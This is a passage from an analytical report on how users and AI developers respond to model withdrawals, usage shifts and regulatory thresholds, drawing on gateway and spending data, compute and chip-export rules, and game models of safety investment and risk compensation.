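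### How far to trust the shares

OpenRouter's published rankings cover recent periods of up to 30 days, so the September and October editions cannot confirm the June figures. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) states that its figures do not describe the whole market or the use of a model through its developer's own service. They therefore leave out people who use Fable 5 in Anthropic's app or buy it directly from Anthropic.

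Token counts are also a poor measure of how many tasks users do. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 uses about 42,000 tokens on a task for which GPT-5.5 uses 16,000. A developer who moved the same work from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2 would appear, by token count, to be doing 2.6 times as much. OpenRouter counts tokens in its model rankings but requests in its market-share chart, so the two can show different results for the same week.

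The table also seems to have gaps. Its eight companies account for 99.8% of traffic in the first week, which leaves almost nothing for other developers on a service with 446 models, and 95.2% in the last week. If the records missed some smaller developers early in the month but included them later, part of Anthropic's apparent decline is an artefact. Comparing Anthropic only with the six listed companies other than GLM avoids this problem, and on that measure its share rose slightly, from 19.1% to 19.9%.

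### Spending during the suspension

The OpenRouter shares count cheap and expensive tokens equally. Vercel also publishes shares of spending, valued at list prices. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that within four days of its release, Fable 5 was receiving 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% to 61% in June, then returned to 65% in July, when Fable 5 was available again.

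Anthropic's share had also been about 61% in April, when no suspension was in force, so the apparent temporary loss and recovery may not have been caused by the suspension. If customers moved expensive work elsewhere in June, they probably moved it to OpenAI, whose share of spending rose from 13.3% to 16.1% even though its share of tokens fell. Open-weight models received less than 4% of spending, too little for GLM-5.2 to have replaced much of Fable 5's revenue.

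Ramp, which provides company credit cards and expense software, uses its records to estimate how many American businesses pay for AI. According to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, the share paying Anthropic rose 1.4 percentage points in June to 42.4%, while OpenAI's fell 0.1 points to 39.5%. The suspension didn't drive large numbers of businesses away from Anthropic. But the measure counts any payment, so a company that moved half its AI work to another supplier would still count as an Anthropic customer.

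Ramp's data are better evidence of splitting. In June, 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI used platforms that give access to many models, including open-weight ones. Of these businesses, 93% also paid Anthropic and 86% also paid OpenAI. Their median AI spending was $248 per employee, against $10.59 for all businesses that paid for AI. Customers like these can easily move work between models (on Vercel's gateway, by changing one line of code), so gateway data probably overstate how readily an ordinary business would switch.

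Gateway customers also change models often, even without a suspension. Among Vercel's larger customers, three in five changed at least a quarter of their mix of models between June and July. A forecaster should use this normal turnover as the baseline for judging any switching during a suspension.

### Who used Fable 5 after its return

When Fable 5 came back, its daily volume on Vercel's gateway returned almost exactly to its level before the suspension, but nine in ten teams that used it in July had not used it before.

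The figures do not show that the original customers left. Fable 5 had been on sale for only four days in June, so most of its eventual customers had not had time to try it. Suppose 1,000 teams used it in July, 100 of which had also used it in June. Nine in ten of the July teams would be new whether June had 100 teams and all of them returned, or 500 teams and 80% of them left. Telling these cases apart would require Vercel to publish the share of June teams that returned.

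How much people use a model matters more than how many people use it, and businesses used Fable 5 sparingly. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that in its first month back, Fable 5 made up 6% of the Anthropic tokens businesses bought and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model at the time, made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens. Ramp's data came from customers of a tool for managing AI spending. These customers are more technical than most businesses, and Ramp thought use elsewhere was probably lower. Vercel's figures imply that Fable 5 had a higher share, about 20% of spending on Anthropic, perhaps because Vercel's customers are mostly software developers.

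Ramp blamed the price, which was about twice that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The tighter filter, the weekly cap and memories of the suspension could also have put people off. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* mentions that Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 conversations for 30 days to detect misuse. This could have deterred users too, and some companies' privacy policies may not allow it. Ramp's data do not separate these causes, but price is a likely one because the businesses kept buying cheaper Anthropic models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that the share of businesses paying Anthropic reached 43.8% in August, and that some companies said they had made cheaper models the default for their staff. Anyone forecasting how such companies will respond to a change in access has to predict managers' budget decisions as well as what employees want to use.

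Online opinion would have been a poor predictor of what users did. *Quantitative Analysis* also tracked comments on the discussion sites Hacker News and Reddit, and found that anger at the government peaked on 12 June, while distrust of Anthropic grew and overtook it in early July. Yet over the same weeks, more businesses started paying Anthropic.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Developers who lose a coding model can usually judge a replacement by whether its code works. Some consumers become attached to a particular model and may not accept a more capable one as a substitute.

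OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and at the same time removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some users complained the change had broken their working routines, and others said they had lost a companion. One user wrote in a Reddit post, which received 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Three days after the launch, Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back. He admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on had been a mistake, and said that people seemed more attached to AI models than to earlier kinds of technology.

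OpenAI had tested whether GPT-5 was better, but a higher score could not show whether people would accept it in place of GPT-4o. The protest doesn't show how common attachment to GPT-4o was either. Its 10,000 upvotes represent about one in 70,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users. A small group that cares a great deal can still get a company to reverse a decision, as the critics of Fable 5's hidden limits also did. To forecast whether a withdrawal will last, it may be more useful to estimate how strongly the most affected users will object than how the average user will respond.

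Protest also makes user behavior harder for outside researchers to study. OpenAI restored GPT-4o so quickly that nobody could observe how many of its users would eventually have settled for GPT-5, moved to a competitor or stopped using chatbots.

### Teenagers and Character.AI

Character.AI, which lets people talk to fictional characters, kept its restriction in place. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November, with a daily time limit until then. No one appears to have published data on where those users went. They could have moved to another chatbot, stayed for the site's other features, stopped altogether or claimed to be adults.

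The company's own count of under-18 users would be a misleading measure of how many teenagers stopped chatting after the ban. If 100 teenagers lose access and 30 of them get back in by posing as adults, the count falls by 100 although only 70 have stopped. A survey of the same teenagers before and after the ban, or data on which apps they open on their phones, would give a better answer. Either would also show whether some of them moved to services with weaker protections, the response that would most undermine the ban's purpose.

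### Better models and growth in use

People who gain access to a more capable model might use AI less, because they can finish their work with fewer requests, or more, because they find more work worth giving it. Economists call the second possibility a Jevons effect, after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, and Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied developers at 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026. During that time, Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2, both large improvements for coding. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) reports that average weekly messages per user rose by 44%. Messages about simple tasks increased by 22% and messages about complex ones by 68%. Developers first used the better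 models for more work of the same difficulty, then moved to harder tasks after four to six weeks. Cursor suggests that people needed time to discover what the models could do and companies needed time to reorganise their work.

Growth also varied by type of work. Messages about documentation rose by 62% and those about reviewing code by 51%, but those about a program's appearance rose by only 15%. This fits the idea that producing code faster creates more code to explain and check.

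The study's conclusion that better AI leads to greater demand for AI is plausible, but the design Melas-Kyriazi describes does not establish it, because it follows one set of companies over time with no comparison group that lacked the new models. Steady growth of 4.7% a month would also produce a 44% rise in eight months, even if no release caused a jump. The rise could have come from developers getting better at using the tool, Cursor improving its own features, or employers pressing staff to use AI more. The delay of four to six weeks makes the cause harder to identify, because anything else that changed in those weeks could also have led people to attempt harder tasks.

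The average number of messages per user can rise even when no developer sends more. If one developer sends 10 messages a week and another sends 50, the average is 30, but it rises to 50 if the first stops using Cursor and drops out of the data. Cursor could rule this out by following only developers who were active throughout. Message counts are an imperfect measure of work anyway, since a developer may send more messages because the model keeps making mistakes. Cursor also profits from the belief that better models make people want more AI.

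The study could be improved by comparing companies that let their staff use only approved models. Those that took two months to approve Opus 4.5 could serve as controls for those that approved it immediately, as later adopters did in Quispe and Xu's study of Claude Code. Researchers could also use the suspension of Fable 5 to test the effect of losing access. If access to a better model makes people use AI more, developers who had adopted Fable 5 should have sent fewer messages to all models combined after 12 June than similar developers who had not. A coding tool that offered Fable 5 alongside competing models would have the records to check this.

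## How developers respond to regulatory thresholds

Many AI rules apply only to companies or models above a certain size. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Lawmakers often use thresholds to spare smaller developers the cost of complying. But a threshold gives developers slightly above it a reason to get under it.

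Suppose a law requires developers to spend $5 million on compliance for each model they train with more computing power than a fixed limit, and each extra 10% of computing power above the limit is worth $4 million to the developer. A developer that had planned to exceed the limit by 5% would lose $2 million by staying within it but save $5 million, so it stays within the limit. A developer that had planned to exceed it by 30% would lose $12 million by staying within it, so it trains the larger model and pays for compliance. The two choices are worth the same at 12.5% above the limit. If all developers made this calculation, many models would be just under the limit and almost none would be between the limit and 12.5% above it.

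Economists use the term "bunching" for an excess of cases just on the lightly regulated side of a threshold. Researchers measure the excess by comparing the observed number of cases with an estimate of how many there would be without the threshold.

### Bunching in Colombian public contracts

In *Discretion at the Margin*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) measured bunching in more than 500,000 Colombian government purchases. Below one threshold, public bodies can buy through a five-day invitation to suppliers and award the contract to the lowest bidder. Above a second threshold, ten times higher, they must hold a full open tender unless the purchase has its own special procedure. Both thresholds depend on the body's budget and rise every January with the minimum wage.

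To estimate the excess, the researchers divided each purchase's estimated value by the buyer's own threshold, so that 1 means exactly at the line. They counted the purchases in steps of 0.01 and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the steps between 0.95 and 1.04, where manipulation would show. The curve, extended across that gap, estimates how many purchases there would have been without the threshold. The excess is

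B = Σ (actual count − count predicted by the curve)

summed over the steps from 0.95 to 1. Just below the small-purchase threshold, the curve predicts about 8,000 purchases, and there were nearly 58,000.

| | Small-purchase threshold | Tender threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Excess purchases just below | 49,631 | 3,157 |
| Excess as a share of purchases in the last 5% below | 86% | 63% |
| Share of the excess matched by missing purchases above | 31% | 80% |

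The threshold changes every January, which helps distinguish its effect from any clustering caused by officials' preference for round numbers. When Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño repeated the analysis with the previous year's threshold, the excess disappeared. They also found no excess at the tender threshold for consulting contracts, which follow the same procedure at any value above the small-purchase line. Chile's government abolished one threshold in 2024, and there was no bunching at that value in the next two years.

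If buyers had only trimmed purchases that were slightly too large, the shortfall in purchases above each threshold would match the excess below it. At the small-purchase threshold, the shortfall is less than a third of the excess. Some buyers may have split large purchases, although a direct check suggested that this explains little. Others may have switched from a different procedure to the small-purchase one because it was so easy. We therefore can't tell from an excess below a threshold what people would otherwise have done.

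In Colombia, purchases bunched below the tender threshold attracted an average of 3.5 bidders, compared with 7 for those just above it. Colombian law lets buyers enlarge a contract by up to half after awarding it, and 46% of the bunched contracts eventually exceeded the threshold. Limits on AI training have the same problem if a developer can finish a model below the limit and then train it further.

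### Compute and revenue thresholds in AI law

The main thresholds for AI models are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion, and California's is ten times higher.

| Measure | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect against hackers | In force |
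| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Report to the federal government | Revoked |
| California's SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | Safety duties | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations; for some duties, also annual revenue above $500 million | Report incidents; above the revenue line, publish a safety framework | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | From January 2027 |

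The EU presumes that a model above its limit poses "systemic risk". The European Commission can also give a model below the limit the same designation, so a developer that trains its model slightly less may still have the same duties.

The EU counts all the computing a developer uses to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and generating artificial training data. A company that modifies someone else's model may become responsible for the result. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, this normally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. A company planning to use 35% would have a reason to stop at 33%.

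Revenue is harder to adjust than training compute. A company with $510 million in sales would have to forgo $10 million of that, or delay it until the next year, to avoid publishing a safety framework that probably costs much less. Splitting the company in two wouldn't help in California, because SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates. Revenue thresholds should therefore cause little bunching, but they leave out a small company that trains a very capable model.

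### Legal gaps in compute thresholds

Lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for a model's capability, which is harder to measure. But some techniques improve a model while adding little or nothing to the official compute count. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined four such techniques in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*.

| Technique | Treatment under the EU's limit | Proposed remedy |
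|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | Probably counts | For the US order, count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training |
| Using an existing model to train a new one (distillation is one method) | The Act does not address it | Cover the new model if the old one was over the limit, or apply a limit ten times lower |
| Enlarging a trained model | The computing counts, but the saving from starting with a trained model does not | Lower the limit to between 2 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 |
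| Using more computing for each answer | Does not count | Convert the excess into an equivalent amount of training and add it |

These are gaps in legal texts, and Pistillo and Villalobos do not report that any developer has exploited them.

SB 1047 would have counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already over the limit. A developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with another 3 × 10^25, and the bill would not have covered the result, even though the total was 1.2 × 10^26. SB 53 closed this gap by including later fine-tuning and other material modifications in the total.

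The proposed 15% rule for fine-tuning is meant to separate routine adjustments from what amounts to retraining. Pistillo and Villalobos took the figure from an earlier study of how models improve with more computing, in which about 14.4% more training produced the smallest statistically detectable improvement. But knowing that an improvement is detectable doesn't help much in judging whether it is dangerous. They also cite a method that greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks with at most 1% extra computing. The rule would also give developers a new threshold to stay under.

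Their last remedy, counting the computing used for each answer, would be hard to enforce because regulators would have to track how people use hundreds of models. Operating costs may also make the gap less attractive to developers. A developer that trains less and computes more per answer saves on compliance costs but pays extra every time someone uses the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that compute thresholds are still useful for identifying models that may be highly capable, but that they do not govern what happens after training.

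Better drafting cannot help if regulators don't know how much compute developers have used. For example, a developer could train a model above the threshold, never release it, and use it to produce a smaller one for sale. A law could cover the smaller model, but only if regulators found out about the larger one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared the European, American and British approaches and found that none included an independent technical way to check reported training compute or to confirm that a developer had disclosed every relevant training run.

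### Nvidia's chips for China

The clearest case of a company fitting a product to an AI-related threshold involves computer chips. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* describes the aim as limiting China's ability to obtain advanced chips, build supercomputers and manufacture advanced semiconductors.

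The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had a processing rating of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The speed of data exchange matters because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached both limits. The company soon began selling China the A800 and later the H800, which had the same processing ratings but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second.

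| Chip | Processing rating | Data exchange (gigabytes per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted in 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Restricted in October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Restricted in 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Restricted in October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Restricted in April 2025; US promised licences in July |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

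Detecting avoidance here doesn't require a fitted curve, because Nvidia was selling the A100 and H100 elsewhere and would have sold them to China without the rule.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the data-exchange test and restricted any chip that exceeded the old processing limit or a new limit on performance density (the processing rating divided by the chip's area). The density limit stops a manufacturer from replacing one powerful chip with several small ones. The law firm Baker McKenzie described the changes as a response to workarounds. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reported that exporters might also have to notify the government before selling chips in a "gray zone" just under the new limits.

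Nvidia then designed the H20, with a rating of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the revised controls would have covered a chip of its density. It had about 15% of the H100's processing rating but could move data in and out of memory faster, which helps in running a trained model. The US also restricted the H20 in April 2025. According to RCR Wireless' *Nvidia confident on resuming sales of H20 chip to China* (2025), Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments, then received assurances in July that it would get licences to resume sales.

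### What DeepSeek did with the H800

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The model's technical report describes how engineers worked around the H800's slower connections. They limited how widely the model sent data between machines, had the chips calculate and communicate at the same time, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. V3 was competitive with leading closed models of the time.

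The 2022 limit on data exchange therefore made DeepSeek do more engineering work but did not stop it from training a strong model. V3 is much weaker evidence about the 2023 revision, because Chinese companies could legally buy H800s until that October. V3 also can't show what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited H100s. Some of DeepSeek's engineering would have been worthwhile on any chip, so not all of it was a response to the controls.

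### The H200 and Beijing's response

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which allows case-by-case licences for chips with a processing rating below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule covers only chips already on sale in the United States when the bureau published it, so manufacturers cannot design new chips to fit the limits. Exporters must explain any changes to a chip's specifications and have an independent American laboratory test the chip. They can send China at most half as many chips as they ship to American customers.

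AMD's MI325X chip has a rating of 20,919, 0.4% below the limit. The chip came before the rule, and BIS fitted the threshold to the chip. The rule names the MI325X as an example of what exporters may sell. A researcher who looked only at the numbers might suspect AMD of designing the chip to stay under the limit. When there are only a few products, a researcher needs to know whether the product or the threshold came first.

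BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials also seem to have concluded that H200 sales could slow China's push to make its own chips.

That required Chinese companies to buy H200s instead of Chinese chips, but Beijing had restricted imports to encourage them to use domestic processors. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported in May 2026 that the approved buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that several large internet companies later obtained about 10,000 chips each, but around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China.

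Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it announced it was no longer shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* noted that the company gave no reason. Officials may have judged correctly what Chinese companies wanted, but forecasting sales also required predicting what the Chinese government would let them import.

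### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could rent time on them abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel said in January 2025 that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as sales to China fell. Some of those chips probably reached China illegally, but smuggling was less attractive while renting seemed legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes BIS's earlier advice that supplying computing capacity was not an export.

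China may now get more advanced computing by renting it overseas than by smuggling chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing from overseas rentals and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule to close this route. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Chip exporters now need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre gives Chinese companies access to chips with a combined processing rating above 12 million, or about 758 H100s. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote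 Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that companies already providing more than this have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence.

The drafters anticipated several ways of staying under the new threshold. They count linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one cluster between two buildings. They expect data centres to check who owns their customers, because a Chinese company could otherwise rent through a spin-off. If a data centre refuses to provide the information, the exporter must generally assume it needs a licence.

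A Chinese company might still adjust to the rule by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, which would be adequate for running many copies of a finished model but awkward for training a large one. It might also rent in the United States, since the rule's text does not cover American data centres, according to National Law Review. Many rental contracts just below 12 million would be bunching of the kind Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño measured, but someone would have to collect the contracts to detect it.

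### Whether developers avoid compute thresholds

In 2024 the legal scholar Sandra Wachter warned that the EU's threshold gives developers an incentive to keep their models below it without making them less dangerous. No public evidence yet shows that developers have done so.

Part of the difficulty is the small number of models. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 that appeared to exceed 10^25 operations at the end of 2024, and none known to exceed 10^26. Suppose researchers expect four models in a range just below the limit and find eight. Even if no one was avoiding the limit, they would see eight or more about 5% of the time. By comparison, the Colombian researchers had more than 167,000 purchases around the small-purchase threshold alone.

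Outsiders also have to estimate the training compute of many models, because developers do not publish it. If an estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations might appear anywhere between 4.5 × 10^24 and 1.8 × 10^25. If many models were clustered just below the EU's limit, errors of that size would spread their estimates across both sides of it.

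A model may fall below the limit for reasons other than avoiding regulation. Training DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, by the usual estimate of six times its 37 billion active parameters times its 14.8 trillion training tokens. That is a third of the EU's limit, but DeepSeek had a restricted supply of chips and good commercial reasons to train cheaply. A company that wanted only to avoid the EU's duties could have used nearly three times as much computing.

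The industry's move towards reinforcement learning and more computing per answer is also weak evidence of avoidance. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. It improves performance on mathematics and programming, which developers want whatever the law says. It also counts as training under the EU and California definitions, so developers cannot use it to stay below the threshold. Only the computing used for each answer is left out of the count, and developers have a commercial reason to use more of it because customers will pay for it when it improves the answers.

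The leading developers would gain little from small adjustments. A company planning to use 10^26 operations would have to cut its training by 90% to get under the EU's threshold, which would probably hurt it far more than complying would. Companies whose plans fall only slightly above a threshold are more likely to avoid it, including those that modify another company's model with about a third of the computing used to train the original. Outsiders know least about these companies because their models attract less attention.

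The European Commission has the power to change the 10^25 threshold, and doing so could provide a better test of whether developers are bunching below it. If they are, the cluster should move with the threshold, as it did in Colombia, and should be absent among developers that do not offer their models in Europe. Regulators would need reliable compute figures both for models above the threshold and for those too small to trigger the duties. For an individual company, an internal planning document showing that it cut a training run to avoid the rules would be sufficient evidence without a statistical test.

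## What game models predict about safety investment under regulation

A developer can decide whether to stay under a compute threshold by weighing its own costs and benefits, but some decisions depend on what others will do. For example, a company that makes a general-purpose model may spend less on safety if it expects its customers to fix the problems or a rival to release first.

A game model specifies the players, the choices open to each, the order in which they move and what each gains from every combination of choices. It usually predicts an equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Because each player's best choice can depend on what the others do, forecasters can use game models to predict how a rule will affect the behaviour of companies it does not cover.

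### A developer and a specialist

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a developer that creates a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The game has five steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety (a floor) for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue from the final product.
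3. The developer brings the model to some level of safety and pays for that work.
4. The specialist adds more safety, or none, and pays for its own work.
5. The product earns revenue, which the companies share.

Either company can walk away, and then both get nothing. In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that matters and a safer product earns more. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much costs four times as much. The profits are

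Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where β₀ is the level of safety the developer reaches, β₁ is the final level, r is the revenue per unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set the two companies' costs.

Suppose that revenue is 2 per unit of safety, the companies share it equally and both cost coefficients are 1. Each company then receives 1 for every unit of safety in the final product. The specialist moves last. If it adds x units, it gains x and pays x², so its best choice is 0.5. The developer expects this, does the same calculation and also adds 0.5. Final safety is 1.0, and each company makes 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

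Now the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach 0.9. The product is already safer than that, but the requirement lowers its safety because the developer knows the specialist must reach 0.9 even from zero. If the developer invests nothing, the specialist spends 0.81 to reach the floor, receives 0.9 and keeps 0.09, which is still better than walking away. The developer receives 0.9 and spends nothing, which beats its earlier 0.75. It therefore stops investing, and final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

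Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring, which means that a safety rule leaves the final product less safe than no rule would have. The same example gives these results for other floors:

| Floor on specialist | Floor on developer | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
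| 0.9 | None | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 | None | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the developer adds nothing, its profit equals the floor, so it prefers to add nothing once the floor is above 0.75. A floor on the specialist alone therefore backfires if it is between 0.75 and 1.0. Below 0.75 it changes nothing, and above 1.0 it raises safety but lets the developer take all the profit.

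Laufer and colleagues proved that every game of this type has a floor that backfires, if both companies get part of the revenue. A floor just below the unregulated level of safety costs the developer almost no revenue but lets it cut much of its investment. The range of harmful floors widens as the developer's share of the revenue grows. In the example, the range runs from 0.9 to 1.0 if the developer gets 20% of the revenue, and from about 0.61 to 1.0 if it gets 80%.

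Equal shares are a strong assumption, because the companies bargain after they hear about the rule, and a specialist that foresees a profit of 0.09 will ask for more than half of the revenue. If they choose the split that maximizes the lower of the two profits, a floor of 0.8 no longer backfires. A floor of 0.9 still does, with the specialist getting 72.5% of the revenue and each company making a profit of about 0.5. Laufer and colleagues also found backfiring under several other standard models of bargaining.

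They then added performance as a second quality that customers pay for and solved 49,686 versions of the game by computer. Setting the specialist's minimum safety level just below the level reached without regulation still backfired. In one example with three specialists, a minimum that applied only to the specialists made two of the three products less safe.

### Floors on both companies

In the example, adding a floor of 0.5 on the developer restores safety to 1.0 because the developer can no longer leave the work to the specialist. Higher floors of 0.6 and 1.2 on the two companies raise safety by a fifth and increase the profits of both.

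The companies do not reach this outcome on their own because each pays the full cost of the safety it adds but receives only half of the revenue. Both would gain if both added more, but the developer has no reason to trust the specialist's promise to do so, because the specialist profits by breaking it once the developer has added more safety. A safety floor that applies to both companies makes the promise enforceable. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies call for regulation.

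The table shows a less flattering reason for a developer to want regulation, which is that it earns most when the rule covers only the specialist. A floor of 0.9 on the specialist alone earns the developer more than floors of 0.6 and 1.2 on both. A developer that asks for regulation may therefore want either a safer product or a rule that moves the cost to its customers. To tell which, a forecaster should look at whom the proposed rule would cover.

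### When backfiring disappears

These results assume that safety is a single quantity and that the specialist can supply whatever the developer leaves out. A specialist can sometimes do this, for example by adding a filter that blocks dosage advice. But a specialist that can only send questions to a hosted model cannot retrain it to remove a dangerous ability. If the specialist in the example could never add more than 0.5, no floor would backfire. The developer would have to supply the rest of the required safety to keep the product on sale, and it would always profit most by adding at least the 0.5 it added without a rule.

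Laufer and colleagues also assume that the regulator enforces the floor perfectly. If nobody enforces it, final safety depends on whether the developer expects the specialist to comply. When the developer has added no safety, a specialist earns 0.09 by obeying the floor of 0.9 and 0.25 by ignoring it and adding 0.5. Final safety is then only 0.5 if the developer wrongly expected the specialist to comply. If the developer knew that the specialist would ignore the rule, it would go back to adding 0.5 itself, and safety would be 1.0.

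The developer must also know the specialist's costs. With a floor of 0.9 and no help from the developer, a specialist whose costs are 20% higher than expected would lose money and drop the product, and the developer would get nothing. A developer that is unsure of its customers' costs has a reason to keep investing, especially if it sells to many specialists.

Reputation could have the same effect. In the model, revenue depends only on the final product, so nobody blames the developer for leaving the work to others. The developer gains 0.15 by adding nothing under a floor of 0.9. If a reputation for careless models would cost it more than that in future sales, it will keep investing.

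Regulation is therefore most likely to backfire when specialists can fix most safety problems themselves, the regulator enforces the rule well, and the developer knows its customers but has little reputation to lose. Laufer and colleagues support this prediction mathematically but do not test it on a real market.

### Spending safety gains on performance

In the backfiring model, the developer does less safety work because somebody else will do it, which economists call crowding out. Companies can also respond to a safety improvement with risk compensation, which means taking more risk, as a driver might speed up after fitting better brakes.

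In a 2022 working paper, Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three co-authors modelled how competing AI developers trade off safety and performance. The group Modeling Cooperation turned the model into an interactive web tool. Each developer chooses a point on a curve that shows the greatest safety available at each level of performance. Suppose researchers discover a cheap way to make AI systems safer and tell everyone. The curve rises, so a developer could release a safer system with the same performance or a more powerful one with the same risk. Competition pushes developers towards more performance, because a developer that holds back may lose to a rival. The extra risk they take can cancel the whole safety gain.

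How much developers compensate for a safety improvement depends on how much performance they can still gain. Reckless developers are already close to the highest performance they can reach, so the improvement makes their systems safer. Moderately careful developers have held some performance back, and a small improvement may lead them to release it. Safety research may therefore help most with the companies that care least about safety. However, the model leaves out the possibility that safety research also raises the performance developers can reach, in which case reckless companies would compensate too.

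Risk compensation does not require competition. *Notes on risk compensation* describes a single company that chooses how capable a system to deploy after outsiders have done some amount of safety work. The system either causes a catastrophe or is safe. With capability C and safety work S, a simple formula for the probability of avoiding catastrophe is

P = e^(−C/S)

The company chooses C to maximise (C + k) × P, where k is how much better it considers having no AI than having a catastrophe. Its best choice is C = S − k, or zero if that is negative. For k = 1, the results are:

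| Safety work | How the company responds | Capability | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Chooses its best level | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | Does not respond | 1 | 78% |
| 4 | Chooses its best level | 3 | 47% |
| 4 | Chooses its best level, with a limit of 1.5 | 1.5 | 69% |

Doubling a company's safety work makes catastrophe more likely if the company is free to triple its capability, but less likely if it soon runs out of useful capability to add. *Notes on risk compensation* uses aeroplanes as an example. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first machines, nobody would fly and few people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements led to more flying and more crashes. Later ones made flying much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

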